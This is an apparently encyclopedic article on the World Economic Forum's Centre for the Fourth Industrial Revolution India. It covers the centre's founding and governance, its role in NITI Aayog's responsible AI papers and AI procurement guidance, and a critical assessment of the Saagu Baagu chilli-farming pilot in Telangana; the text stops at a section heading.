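# The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution India and its responsible AI work

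## The founding in Mumbai in 2018 and how the centre is run

The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution India (C4IR India) is a technology policy centre near Mumbai that opened in October 2018. It belongs to the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation best known for its yearly meeting of politicians and executives in Davos. Its staff write policy frameworks, advise ministries and set up pilot projects with Indian state governments, in fields such as AI, farming, drones and health. They cannot make rules, so a framework takes effect only if a ministry, a state or a company adopts it. This makes the centre hard to judge, because several bodies can usually claim the same result.

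"Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for the current wave of technologies, including AI, robotics, connected sensors and blockchain. The Forum started a network of centres under that name in 2017, with headquarters in San Francisco to be close to the technology companies it wanted to involve. Brende and Sonmez (2018) wrote in *Making technology work for 1.3 billion Indians* that the network's task was to shape new technologies in the public interest while limiting their risks. Børge Brende was then the Forum's president, and Murat Sonmez ran the network.

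The Forum calls its method "co-designing" policy. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups work on a framework together from the start, whereas usually a government drafts a rule and companies then comment on it. The groups try the framework out in one place and then offer it to other governments. Purushottam Kaushik, who later headed the Indian centre, outlined the Forum's process in the slides *Role and potential of 4IR technologies for inclusive and sustainable development* (2021). The Forum first builds a community of interested parties, then publishes reports and frameworks meant "to influence government priorities, business strategies and public opinion", and its partners carry out projects. The method establishes who takes part early on, but it is much less clear who decides when participants disagree, or what a farmers' group can do if a company and a ministry have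 already agreed.

### From Davos to New Delhi

The first public word of an Indian centre came from Davos on 22 January 2018. Devendra Fadnavis, the chief minister of Maharashtra, the state of which Mumbai is the capital, announced on Twitter a centre that would work on robotics, AI and drones for agriculture, as Scroll.in reported in *India at Davos*. Reliance Industries, the energy, telecoms and retail conglomerate that Mukesh Ambani chairs, issued a statement the same day. In Reliance's version, which Firstpost (2018) carried, the Forum and Reliance would set up the centre together as a "sister" to the one in San Francisco. (Firstpost disclosed that its own parent company was under the control of a Reliance-owned trust.)

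Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the centre in New Delhi on 11 October 2018. It was the fourth in the world after San Francisco, Tokyo and Beijing, according to the prime minister's website, narendramodi.in. Modi said the centre would help design government policy on emerging technologies.

The World Economic Forum (2018) no longer mentioned Reliance in its launch release, which described a partnership with the Indian government. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, would coordinate the partnership for the government and steer the centre's work among the ministries. The Forum planned two national projects. One would widen access to data so that more organisations could build AI for education, healthcare and agriculture. The other would use smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement, to raise productivity and make transactions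 more transparent. The states would take on the third starting area, drones.

The promises that came with the launch varied a good deal in how firm they were. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, said the think tank and the centre would run pilots to find uses for AI and blockchain. Fadnavis committed Maharashtra to a farm-drone project. Andhra Pradesh, a state on the south-east coast, appeared in the release as a partner that would pilot the centre's policies, but the release gave it no project. (The state did join the network in its own right in January 2026, as host of a centre for energy and cyber resilience.)

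That November, Udayavani's *Use of drones, artificial intelligence will change face of agri sector* (2018) gave a third account of the founding, in which the Forum signed a memorandum of understanding with Maharashtra to set up the centre in Navi Mumbai, the satellite city across the harbour. Reliance, Maharashtra and the national government can therefore each claim to be the founding partner. The three accounts are compatible, because a company could have provided premises while one government provided a mandate and the other a first project. But the terms on which each joined do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what each contributed.

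### The Maharashtra drone survey

Maharashtra made the most concrete promise of the launch. Brende and Sonmez wrote that drones would map all the farmland in an entire district, in what they called the largest drone mapping effort in India's history. *How India can become a global leader in drone technology* (2018), a World Economic Forum article from the same month, described two districts to start and called the project the largest such operation in history anywhere. Work would begin in December 2018 and finish within the winter cropping season. The maps would go into a shared data store that government departments and companies could use to advise farmers on yields, soil, pests and irrigation. A committee of the parties involved would protect farmers' privacy and see that the benefits spread widely.

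The centre did hold a workshop at the Sahyadri Guest House in Mumbai, which Fadnavis addressed on 29 November 2018. Udayavani reported that he talked of combining drone images with readings from weather stations in the state's 2,000 revenue circles. In January 2019, when the survey should have been well under way, NDTV spoke to Timothy Reuter, who led the Forum's drone work, and reported that the partnership was "exploring" uses for drones. Future Farming's *Indian state turns to drones to modernise agriculture* (2019) still used the same word in April.

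No public account of the survey flights seems to exist, and other bodies carried out the drone work that did go ahead in Maharashtra in 2019. In June the state began MahaAGRITECH, which combines satellite images, drones and field data from mobile phones. *Digital Agriculture*, from India's National Remote Sensing Centre (NRSC), credits that project to the NRSC, the state's own remote sensing centre and the state agriculture department. In July the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, started a drone survey, described in Krishi Jagran's *Government to Map 40,000 Villages in Maharashtra Using Drones*, that covered the inhabited parts of villages but not the fields.

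The centre's workshop may have influenced the state's thinking, but there is no published evidence that it did. The most likely explanation is that the original plan lapsed. In August 2026 Fadnavis was back at the Sahyadri Guest House reviewing a proposal for a new farm pilot using AI, satellites and drones, this time for 10,000 farmers, according to ThePrint's *Maharashtra govt to pilot AI-powered farming project with 10,000 farmers*.

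### Host, office and money

The World Economic Forum describes its network as a community of independent centres, of which there were 24 in 18 countries by the middle of 2026. The Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists a host for each centre. Many hosts are government bodies, such as the Ministry of Finance in Qatar or the Israel Innovation Authority, and others are universities or foundations. C4IR India is the only centre hosted by the Forum itself, which makes it an exception to the description of the centres as independent. The report also lists two of its agriculture leads as Forum staff, under the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation. The centres in San Francisco, Tokyo and Beijing are no longer listed, so the Indian centre is now the oldest on the list.

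A centre's host determines who can give it instructions. C4IR India answers to the Forum, whereas a centre inside a ministry would answer to a minister, at least on paper. NITI Aayog's part is to connect the centre with the ministries, but it would be hard to establish from outside how active that coordination still is. The centre's current web page, the World Economic Forum's *C4IR India*, says that NITI Aayog coordinates the collaboration. The 2026 impact report doesn't include the think tank among its roughly 90 partners, though it includes four national ministries, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser and several states. The omission may mean little, since a coordinator need not count as a partner. The best evidence of a working relationship is the older responsible AI papers that NITI Aayog produced with the centre's help.

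Reliance's role is the least clear part of the arrangement. The centre's address is on the ground floor of Building 1, Reliance Corporate Park, the company's campus in Navi Mumbai, and Reliance Industries is on the partner list. According to the caption of a photograph that Reliance supplied to the Jio Institute's online exhibit *World Economic Forum sets up Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022), the Forum set up the centre in partnership with the company. On its public pages about the centre, the Forum does not disclose whether the centre pays rent or whether Reliance has ever given it money or staff. The centre's location and the partnership are reasons to ask whether Reliance influences it, but they do not prove that it does, and there is no public evidence that Reliance directs the centre's work.

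The centre's legal form suggests how it is funded. Its page lists its address as "The World Economic Forum India Liaison Office", and *India at forefront of age defined by technological evolution* (2025), a news agency story in Business Standard, calls the centre itself the liaison office. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Master Directions*, its rules for foreign organisations, a liaison office may act only as a channel of communication for its head office. It cannot earn income in India, and the head office must cover all its expenses from abroad. If the Forum registered the centre on those terms, its head office in Geneva pays the running costs, and Indian companies could support the centre only indirectly, for instance through the fees they pay to the Forum.

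However, that is an inference from a label. The rules may have changed since that text, the Forum's registration is unconfirmed, and a body that helps to design and run pilots does not quite fit a category meant for passing on messages. Neither the centre's web page nor its profile in the impact report gives a budget figure. In 2018 Udayavani called it a "multi-million dollar centre", but gave no breakdown and did not say who was paying.

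### Who leads it

It is unclear who ran the centre in its first year and a half. The World Economic Forum's *Jayant Narayan* describes Narayan as a Forum official who helped build the strategy and operations of the network, including the Indian centre, but not as the centre's head. Purushottam Kaushik joined the Forum in March 2020 and became the centre's head and main public representative. Kaushik had worked in technology sales and had no background in government. Smart Cities Asia's *Purushottam Kaushik* lists sales posts at telecoms equipment makers from 1995, then seven years at Cisco in India, ending as a managing director of sales, and a period as a senior adviser at McKinsey.

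An earlier version of the World Economic Forum's *C4IR India* page, from January 2025 or later, listed Kaushik first in the team, as head, and Satyanarayana Jeedigunta second, as chief adviser. The current page lists neither, and the team on it has shrunk from 17 people to 13. Arunima Sarkar now comes first, as "Head, Initiatives - C4IR Network and Partner Engagement", a job that covers the whole network. Nobody on the page has the title of head of the Indian centre. Sarkar's World Economic Forum profile, *Arunima Sarkar*, describes a global brief for frontier technologies and earlier work at the consultancy Accenture, but does not mention running the centre.

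The Forum does not appear to have announced when or why Kaushik left. It may have merged the post into a global role or left it unfilled. The first would fit with the Forum hosting the centre, since a host can reorganise its own staff without asking a ministry, but the team page does not show which happened.

### The dispute over corporate influence

Critics of the Forum have long objected to the co-design method. Harris Gleckman, a former United Nations official, argued in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018) that multistakeholder groups give companies a part in public decisions without a public mandate. Voters can remove a government, and a legislature has rules about who sits in it, but the convener of a multistakeholder group picks the participants, and nobody is clearly liable if the outcome is bad. In 2019, after the Forum signed a partnership agreement with the United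 Nations, several hundred civil society organisations called on the UN to end it, saying it gave large companies privileged access. Both criticisms concern the Forum's place in global governance rather than the centre in India, and they don't show that a company skewed a particular Indian policy in its favour.

The general worry applies to the centre in some ways. Its partners include the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads national AI policy, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Infosys, which sell AI to governments. The centre has written guidance on how governments should buy AI. In 2022 it also produced a drone report with the Adani Group, a conglomerate whose defence arm makes drones. The World Economic Forum announced the report under the headline *Drones to Create $100bn GDP boost and Millions of Jobs in India* (2022). That forecast could be right, but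 a drone maker gains if officials believe it, so it deserves less weight than an estimate from someone with no financial interest in drones.

The Forum argues in its defence that governments cannot govern these technologies well alone. Companies hold much of the expertise and data, and a rule that officials write without them may be unworkable. Brende and Sonmez described the Indian centre as a "trusted space" where the parties could test a policy before anyone scaled it up, and they wanted the gains to reach more than "just the few". Kaushik made a similar case in *Fourth industrial revolution*, a 2022 article in Down To Earth, saying that inclusive policy needs to consider government, industry, start-ups, civil society and consumers together. The centre also has no power to impose anything. Officials can ignore its advice, and they answer to voters if they take it.

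This is a reasonable argument for the centre to consult companies, but a weaker defence of the mix of people it consults, because it depends on other groups being well represented. The 2026 partner list includes non-profits such as Digital Green, which works with small farmers, and the Public Health Foundation of India, along with several charitable foundations, two of them named after Shell and Walmart. It has no recognisable farmers' union, consumer association or digital rights group, although the launch release had promised farmer organisations a role in designing Maharashtra's data platform. Such groups may have attended workshops without becoming partners.

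## Responsible AI principles and procurement guidance, 2019 to 2022

The centre's best-documented work for the national government is helping its think tank, NITI Aayog, with two papers on responsible AI, which means building and using AI under stated principles such as safety, equality and privacy. NITI Aayog had already called for guidelines on responsible AI, along with more research, training and adoption, in its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, published in June 2018, four months before the centre opened.

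The centre became involved at the consultation stage, when it organised a workshop in December 2019. The World Economic Forum (2020) describes the working document that followed as a product of that workshop. NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) went to a group of experts on 21 July 2020 and was open for comment until 20 August. Part 1 of the final text, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), set out seven principles in February 2021. Part 2 (Satish and Syal, 2021) followed in August and explained how government, companies and universities could put them into practice.

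### Who contributed what

Rohit Satish of NITI Aayog worked on both parts, with NITI Aayog colleagues Tanay Mahindru on the first and Preeti Syal on the second. Both parts name the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution as "knowledge partner", meaning an outside body that supplies expertise to a government document without owning or approving it. Part 1 thanks Arunima Sarkar and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the Forum's AI work worldwide, while Part 2 thanks only Sarkar. Neither acknowledgement specifies the Indian centre, so some of the help may have come from the wider network.

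Other contributors included Google, Rohini Srivathsa of Microsoft, the engineering association IEEE, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy (a Delhi research group), several ministries and the central bank. Balaraman Ravindran's team at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras worked on both parts, according to CeRAI, the institute's centre for responsible AI. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldass gave legal advice on Part 2. For Part 1, the acknowledgements list "legal inputs enabled by Microsoft" but don't specify whether Microsoft paid for the advice or supplied it. As AI suppliers, Google and Microsoft had a stake in the result, but the papers don't show what either company asked for.

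The central rule of Part 2, that requirements should get stricter as the potential for harm rises, follows the wording of Germany's Data Ethics Commission almost exactly, and Satish and Syal cite the commission. The Forum's material is in an appendix of examples, which describes its toolkit for company boards and its framework for healthcare chatbots. On this evidence, the centre can claim a large part in the consultation, but its share of the content is probably smaller and impossible to measure. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes both papers as a collaboration with the centre, and NITI Aayog used the same word, but it could cover anything from hosting a workshop to drafting chapters.

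The centre seems to have had no part in the third paper of the series. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022) tested the principles on Digi Yatra, a scheme that lets air passengers board by face scan. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy was the knowledge partner this time. The acknowledgements do not mention the Forum, although the summary notes its role in the 2019 consultations. The later version, Vidhi's *Adopting the Framework* (2024), describes a study that Vidhi conducted with NITI Aayog funding.

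### The seven principles and the constitution

Part 1 covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for a specific task. Its principles, in short, are:

1. Safety and reliability. The system works as intended, someone monitors it throughout its life, and people it harms can get redress and compensation.
2. Equality. It treats people alike if their circumstances are alike in the ways that matter to the decision.
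3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination. It does not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity, or deepen old divisions of religion, race, caste or sex.
4. Privacy and security. Only authorised people can reach the training data.
5. Transparency. Developers record how the system works and open it to outside audit as far as possible.
6. Accountability. Everyone who designs, develops or deploys the system answers for their own actions and assesses the risks.
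7. Positive human values. The system promotes such values and does not disturb social harmony.

Most of this resembles the AI principles of other countries, but the legal argument for it is particular to India. NITI Aayog derived the principles from the constitution, mainly from Article 14 (equality before the law), Articles 15 and 16 (no discrimination by religion, caste, sex and similar markers), Article 21 (life, which the Supreme Court has read to include privacy) and Article 38 (the state's duty to reduce inequality). It connected these through "constitutional morality", the doctrine that the constitution's values take priority over the moral views of the majority. The Supreme Court relied on that doctrine when it decriminalised gay sex in *Navtej Johar* (2018).

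The seventh principle fits badly with this, because a court that protects a minority against majority opinion may disturb social harmony, at least for a time. The paper does not explain which should take priority. The constitutional argument is also limited, because fundamental rights in India mostly bind the state and courts cannot directly enforce Article 38. The argument is therefore strongest where a government body uses AI itself, which makes government purchasing the natural place to apply the principles.

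### How Part 2 would have worked

Satish and Syal proposed matching regulation to risk. If a system could violate fundamental rights or was very likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and compulsory responsible AI practices. For low-risk uses, companies could regulate themselves, with a way for users to complain. If the risk was unknown, regulators could use a sandbox, a controlled setting in which they watch a product before general use. (The centre published a white paper on sandboxes in 2025, which Business Today covered in *World Economic Forum launches AI Playbook, Sandbox White Paper* (2025).) Existing regulators, such as those for finance and health, would continue to oversee their own fields.

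Part 2 contains no thresholds for deciding which uses of AI are high-risk. Satish and Syal proposed that a new Council for Ethics and Technology make that decision with the sector regulators. The council would be an independent advisory body of technical, legal and social science experts, with seats for industry, civil society and national security. It would also update the principles, coordinate policy between ministries and states, and write model documents for government purchases of AI.

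Much depended on the proposed council, which did not exist, and the government does not appear to have set one up under that name. NITI Aayog could not create it by publishing a paper, and the Observer Research Foundation noted that the electronics ministry, MeitY, was meanwhile taking over as the lead agency on AI. The sliding scale of scrutiny was sensible, but without the council nobody was assigned to apply it.

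### AI Procurement in a Box

The Forum had by then published much more detailed advice on public procurement, the process by which government bodies buy goods and services. World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) came out in June of that year, from a project that, according to the World Economic Forum, began in November 2018. Its ten guidelines tell a government buyer to:

1. describe the problem and leave room for different solutions and for trials;
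2. define the public benefit and assess the risks before starting;
3. fit the purchase into the government's wider AI strategy;
4. write the relevant laws and codes of practice into the tender;
5. check whether the necessary data exists and who may use it;
6. disclose the data's known flaws, including bias;
7. put together a diverse team with technical, legal, ethical and subject expertise;
8. insist on accountability and on decisions that people can understand and contest;
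9. keep the supplier involved after the sale, for training and continued testing;
10. give small and new suppliers a fair chance, and avoid dependence on one company.

The Indian centre had no visible part in this document. The five lead authors were Sabine Gerdon, on loan from the British government; Eddan Katz of the Forum; Emilie LeGrand, a student fellow from McGill University; Gordon Morrison of the software company Splunk; and Julián Torres Santeli, on loan from the consultancy Deloitte. They drew on discussions in eight cities, none of them in India. Companies that sell to governments were closely involved, and three of the guide's four boxed texts present Google's tools and practices. But an incumbent supplier would not want most of the advice, which is for buyers to demand open standards, outside audits and access to the data the system produces.

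The World Economic Forum planned its first pilots with the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Colombia. According to the Forum, the accompanying workbook draws on workshops and trials in the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. India appears two years later in the Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), which lists it among four countries where "various pilots and use cases have taken place". The passage names no Indian ministry, state or hospital, and there seems to be no public account of an Indian pilot. The activity in India could have been a workshop or a small trial. It would be a mistake to count India as a country that tested the guidelines until someone identifies the buyer and the purchase.

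Brazil has two documented pilots of the guidelines. In 2021 the network's Brazilian centre worked with the São Paulo metro on software to predict track faults, and with Hospital das Clínicas, the country's largest health complex, on connecting more than 60 computer systems. Between them, the pilots covered seven of the ten guidelines, leaving out public benefit and risk, alignment with national strategy, and follow-up after the sale. The World Economic Forum also reported that Brazilian public bodies had built at least 33 of 44 known AI tools themselves, so purchasing advice would not have applied to most of them. Such advice may matter more in India, where, according to Satish and Syal, the government had developed most of its AI systems with private companies.

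### What Part 2 advised on buying

In Part 2's four-paragraph section on procurement, Satish and Syal recommended model tender documents, contract terms on who is liable if someone uses the AI in breach of the principles, and expert committees for complicated projects. They also wanted specific indicators of trustworthiness and ways to measure them. But they warned that more regulatory layers could be "counter-productive" and said the process should not cause delays. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommended that the government make responsible AI practices mandatory in its purchases. The two positions are compatible only if the mandatory practices are few and clear, and the paper does not list them.

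NITI Aayog's draft, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, was tougher than the version that followed in August. The draft, open for comment until 15 January 2021, proposed an ethics committee for the purchase, development and operation of AI systems. The committee would be accountable for compliance, include a representative of the people the system affected, and ensure that whistleblowers were protected. Under the draft, benchmarks could also become compulsory for public buyers. In the August version, the committee was an optional advisory mechanism, and "operationalizing" had replaced "enforcement" in the title. There seems to be no published explanation for the change, so it would be unfair to attribute it to the companies or the centre.

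Satish and Syal did not list AI Procurement in a Box among their example frameworks, although the Forum, their knowledge partner's parent organisation, had published it 14 months earlier. The shared content, such as mixed teams of experts, is too generic to show that they borrowed from it. If the centre pressed NITI Aayog to adopt the Forum's procurement guidelines, it had little success.

### An example: buying an X-ray screening tool

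Suppose a state health department wants software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, so that doctors in district hospitals see the most worrying ones first.

At the tender stage, the World Economic Forum advises the department to describe its problem, such as a week's wait for a specialist to read X-rays, and let companies suggest solutions. The department would first assess the risks and check whether it has usable X-rays for testing the products. If most of its images come from new machines in city hospitals, it should say so and ask bidders how they would handle images from older rural machines. It might also pay several companies to build prototypes. The guide's model is a British scheme in which five companies get up to £50,000 each for 12 weeks and the best two then get up to £500,000 each.

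NITI Aayog's version would start with a model tender and a panel of experts. NITI Aayog gives more practical advice in the self-assessment guide at the back of Part 1, where it tells buyers to write fairness goals, applicable laws and the vendor's responsibilities into the procurement document. For this purchase, a fairness goal might be that the software misses no more cases among women than among men.

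The Forum's guide is most useful on the contract. The department should secure access to the results the software produces, the right to an independent audit, and licence terms that would let another company maintain the system. The supplier should train hospital staff and may not keep patients' data once the project ends. Part 2 would add a liability clause settling in advance how responsibility is divided between the supplier, the hospital and the doctor if the software clears a patient who has tuberculosis. Neither document includes a model for this clause, though a department's lawyers would probably find it the hardest part to write.

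The Forum advises regular testing after installation against agreed minimum standards, and a schedule for updating the model with new data. Part 1 adds error rates for different patient groups, access for outside researchers and a complaints process, ideally free for patients. Part 2's procurement section has almost nothing on this stage except a general wish that projects follow the principles.

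### How the purchasing rules get in the way

Under India's General Financial Rules of 2017, which govern central government purchases, a contract should ordinarily go to the lowest-priced bidder that meets the requirements. States have their own rules, and many also favour the lowest price. Typically a committee first checks which bids meet the technical requirements, then compares prices.

In a hypothetical tender, one tool catches 95 of every 100 tuberculosis cases and costs 30 rupees a scan, while another catches 88 and costs 20 rupees. If the tender requires 85, both pass and the cheaper one wins, so seven more cases in every 100 go undetected. Finance ministry instructions from October 2021 let central bodies give quality up to 30% of the weight when they buy certain services. Even at 30%, if each tool's quality score equals its detection rate and price counts for the rest, the better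 tool wins only if it costs less than about 20.6 rupees a scan.

The department can avoid this by requiring 95 from the start. Under lowest-price selection, a quality that the tender does not require counts for almost nothing, so Satish and Syal's call for specific, measurable indicators is more useful than it first looks. Lowest-price selection also makes the Forum's first guideline hard to follow. An open problem statement attracts very different proposals, and an official who has to justify a choice to auditors will find it hard to compare them on price. The guideline suits a government whose rules allow staged competitions, and India would have needed to change or supplement its rules before many departments could follow it.

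There is little direct evidence on how Indian government departments buy AI. In January 2023, Nair, a lawyer at IBM, wrote in *Government AI Procurement in India* that departments rarely followed the electronics ministry's guidance on buying technology, and that India had no common framework for buying AI. Nair suggested adopting the main points of the Forum's guidelines. Critics said that one of the article's examples, a facial recognition tender from the National Crime Records Bureau, ignored privacy and discrimination.

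Nair's account is nearly four years old and may not describe purchasing in 2026. If the guidance influenced purchasing, the effect would appear in tenders as requirements for outside audits or for error rates by patient group. It would take a survey of tenders to show how common those requirements are. The Forum's mention of an Indian pilot is the closest thing to evidence of influence so far, but it is too vague to show much.

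### Karnataka's "internet of ethical things"

The centre also tried to work on ethics with the state of Karnataka. In a September 2022 article in Down To Earth, Kaushik described a joint centre with the state on the "internet of ethical things", a play on the "internet of things", the network of connected sensors and devices. Kaushik called it a one-of-a-kind facility for making technologies in various industries more ethical and responsible, but named no project, publication or company that had used it. No concrete output seems to be on public record, so it is certain only that the centre announced the facility.

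### Was voluntary guidance enough?

Nobody was required to follow this guidance, and the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, raised a version of that objection in its comments on the 2020 draft. NITI Aayog wanted India to become an "AI garage", a place to develop solutions that other developing countries could use. The group worried that without a law on AI, Indians could end up as "guinea pigs" for untested products. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, which had contributed to both papers, later called for legislative or regulatory mandates in *Leveraging Responsible Tech*.

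Satish and Syal had reasonable grounds to favour a flexible approach. An AI system that recommends films doesn't need the same rules as one that diagnoses cancer, and a law written in 2021 would have quickly become outdated. Compliance costs are also harder for a start-up to bear than for Google. India already had finance and health regulators who knew their fields better than a new AI authority would.

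These arguments are fairly convincing for private companies, but much weaker for the government's own purchases. A government does not need a new law to set conditions on what it buys. The finance ministry could have required an error-rate test and an audit clause in every tender for high-risk AI, and changed them a year later if they worked badly. Satish and Syal recommended compulsory practices in this area, so the main failure was that no ministry with the power to adopt them seems to have done so. The centre could not have forced a ministry to act, but it could have published an account of the Indian pilot that the Forum says took place, naming the buyer and explaining what went wrong.

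## Farming, data and drone projects with the states, 2019 to 2024

The centre's largest claims are about farming. It began its Artificial Intelligence for Agriculture Innovation (AI4AI) programme in June 2020 with the national agriculture ministry and Telangana, a state in south-central India. *Farmers in India are using AI for agriculture* (Jurgens and Kaushik, 2024) describes more than 45 workshops over eight months on what kept new technology from small farmers. Many of the obstacles had little to do with the technology. According to the World Economic Forum's *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023), farm technology companies were each collecting some 15 to 20 datasets that government departments might already hold. Reaching small farmers individually cost too much for a start-up, and many founders knew more about software than about farming.

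The centre proposed a partnership in which the state would lower these costs without buying the services itself. The World Economic Forum's *How to make digital transformation of agriculture work. Lessons from Telangana* (2023) lists the partnership's four parts: services along a crop's route from field to buyer, a sandbox for testing products, a data exchange, and rules for managing the data. Telangana was the first state to adopt the plan. It called the project Saagu Baagu, Telugu for "agricultural progress", and started with chilli farmers in Khammam district.

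The state's agriculture and IT departments managed the pilot and lent it field workers, and the state agricultural university supplied expertise. The Gates Foundation paid the non-profit Digital Green to implement the pilot with three companies, AgNext, KrishiTantra and Kalgudi. The World Economic Forum describes its centre's part as "thought leadership" in designing the project and bringing the others together. The centre can therefore take credit for designing the arrangement, and perhaps some credit for persuading the state to join, but other organisations built the tools and worked with the farmers.

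Most of those organisations were also working together elsewhere. Digital Green's *National Workshop on Digital Innovations for Chilli Farmers* (2023) describes eMircha, a project in Telangana and neighbouring Andhra Pradesh with the same funder and three companies, and much the same services. eMircha had reached 43,000 chilli farmers by February 2023, about six times as many as enrolled in Saagu Baagu. This overlap makes it harder to say what the centre added. It most likely added closer cooperation from the Telangana government, since the tools and the money were available without the Forum.

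### What a chilli farmer received

Farmers who joined could get advice through a WhatsApp chatbot. They chose their crop and entered its age, and the chatbot sent messages suited to that stage, at six in the evening for chilli. Farmers could also look up advice when they wanted it, and the chatbot asked them for photographs of their fields. Sending messages on a crop calendar takes little AI, and the World Economic Forum, which calls the service AI-based, does not explain what else the AI did. Much of the advice came from field workers with government support, who held 673 sessions on pests and diseases, often using videos, and signed farmers up for the chatbot.

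KrishiTantra tested soil with a machine that measured 12 properties in 20 minutes, while a laboratory took 20 to 25 days to send results. AgNext graded the dried chillies, which traders normally judge by eye, and issued a quality certificate. The Forum describes both services as AI-based. Its report is inconsistent about how the grading worked, as one passage mentions spectroscopy, which analyses the light a sample absorbs or reflects, and another mentions stereoscopy, which combines images from two angles. *High Yields for Small Farms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to computer vision.

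Kalgudi ran the sales platform, where farmers could offer their crop to more distant buyers and order seeds and other supplies. The World Economic Forum's description of the platform mentions no use of AI. It reports that farmers who sold through the platform earned 1,870 rupees (about $23) more per 100 kg than through the usual channels, so the platform may have made a considerable difference to incomes. Most sources of the gain were ordinary, such as lower commissions and savings on transport and packaging.

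Farmers took up these services unevenly. About 7,000 enrolled, but 17,408 attended the advice sessions because they were open to everyone. By March 2023 AgNext had used three machines to test samples for 3,976 farmers. A certificate raises the price only if the buyer trusts it, and AgNext introduced 35 traders to the system only in the last three months of the pilot. Digital Green listed 5,000 farmers on Kalgudi's platform, but the Forum did not report how many of them sold anything there. It acknowledged that some might not, because many farmers buy supplies on credit from a local dealer or sell to a local trader who pays cash at once.

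The pilot was also smaller than the state first planned. In March 2022, officials expected to train 15,000 farmers in Khammam through Digital Green and the company DeHaat, according to Telangana Today's *15,000 chilli farmers to be trained under Saagu-Baagu in Khammam* (2022). The Forum's later list of those who carried out the pilot does not include DeHaat.

### How good is the evidence?

Jurgens and Kaushik reported that chilli yields rose 21% per acre, pesticide use fell 9%, fertiliser use fell 5%, and better quality raised prices by 8%. These would be very good results for a package of advice, tests and a sales website. But the Forum has not published how they were measured, and there does not seem to be a public comparison with similar farmers outside the project.

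The accounts also disagree on how long the pilot lasted. Jurgens and Kaushik gave 18 months and three crop cycles. The Government of Telangana's *Request for Expression of Interest For 'Saagu Baagu' Project 2.0* (2023) dates the pilot from May 2022 to March 2023, or 11 months. NITI Aayog's *Reimagining Agriculture* (2025) refers to "a single season", and puts the price gain at 11% and the fall in "input use" at 9%. Its footnote describes the pilot but cites no evaluation, and NITI Aayog is the centre's coordinating partner, so its praise is not independent confirmation.

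The length matters because a single good season can look like a successful project. At Digital Green's workshop in February 2023, an Andhra Pradesh horticulture official said that untimely rain the year before had cut chilli yields by 25% and tripled farmers' spending. If Khammam had a similar year and the project used it as the baseline, a recovery from 75% of the normal yield to 100% would be a 33% rise, which is more than the whole reported gain. Spending on pesticide would probably fall as well. The official was talking about the neighbouring state, and the project may have used a different baseline. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the weather as the cause of the gain. A comparison with other Khammam farmers in the same season could.

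The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Digital Public Infrastructure for the Agriculture Sector* (2024) attributes the income result to a "recent study" by AI4AI, the state government and Digital Green, the bodies that designed and ran the project. The Forum's June 2023 report listed yield and household income among the things to measure but gave no result for either.

The closest thing to outside evidence covers only Kalgudi's platform, in a different district. Malleswari, Uma Devi and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of E-Commerce Platform on Price and Revenue of Chilli Cultivators*, surveyed 70 users and 140 non-users in Guntur, Andhra Pradesh. They compared users with non-users who were about as likely to use the platform, given their age, experience, phone ownership and other characteristics. Users got prices 5% to 7% higher and incomes 10% to 14% higher. The method cannot adjust for unmeasured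 differences, such as a farmer's skill at bargaining, and one co-author leads the innovation hub that helped to establish Kalgudi. The results still make the pilot's 8% price gain look plausible, but the income gain in the study is far short of a doubling.

With 7,000 farmers and a staged rollout, Saagu Baagu could have run a stronger test at modest extra cost by randomly choosing which farmers joined first. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, which studied a phone advice service for 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, in eastern India.

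### Did farmers' incomes double?

The Forum's most quoted result is that incomes doubled. A 21% higher yield sold at an 8% higher price brings in about 31% more revenue (1.21 × 1.08 = 1.307). If costs stay the same, all of the extra revenue is profit, so profit doubles only if it was originally about 31% of revenue. Profit would rise by about 61% for a farmer who originally kept half of revenue as profit, and by about 153% for one who kept a fifth.

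The Forum's publications are also unclear about what doubled. Jurgens and Kaushik wrote of a "surge in net income: $800 per acre in a single crop cycle", which could mean the new income or the increase. In the World Economic Forum's *AI for agriculture*, incomes rose by more than 66,000 rupees, or about $800, per acre. The World Economic Forum briefing likewise gives an increase of about $2,000 per hectare, which is roughly $800 per acre. If profit doubled and costs did not change, the two readings imply very different farms:

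| Rupees per acre, per crop | $800 is the increase | $800 is the new income |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before | 66,000 | 33,000 |
| Profit after | 132,000 | 66,000 |
| Revenue before | about 215,000 | about 108,000 |
| Costs | about 149,000 | about 75,000 |

The first reading fits other data better. Telangana produced 328,000 tonnes of chilli on 210,000 acres in 2019–20, or about 1,560 kg per acre, according to the Forum's pilot report. Non-users in the Guntur study received roughly 15,300 rupees per 100 kg, so an acre would bring in about 239,000 rupees at that price. The second reading would require less than half that revenue.

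So the claim is at least arithmetically possible. A bigger crop would have cost more to pick, but savings on pesticide and fertiliser would have offset some of that. The main doubt is whether the project caused the 21% rise in yield, because most of the extra income depends on it. If the yield was recovering from a bad year and the project caused only the 8% price gain, the same farm's profit would still rise by about 17,000 rupees, or 26%.

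### The expansion to 500,000 farmers

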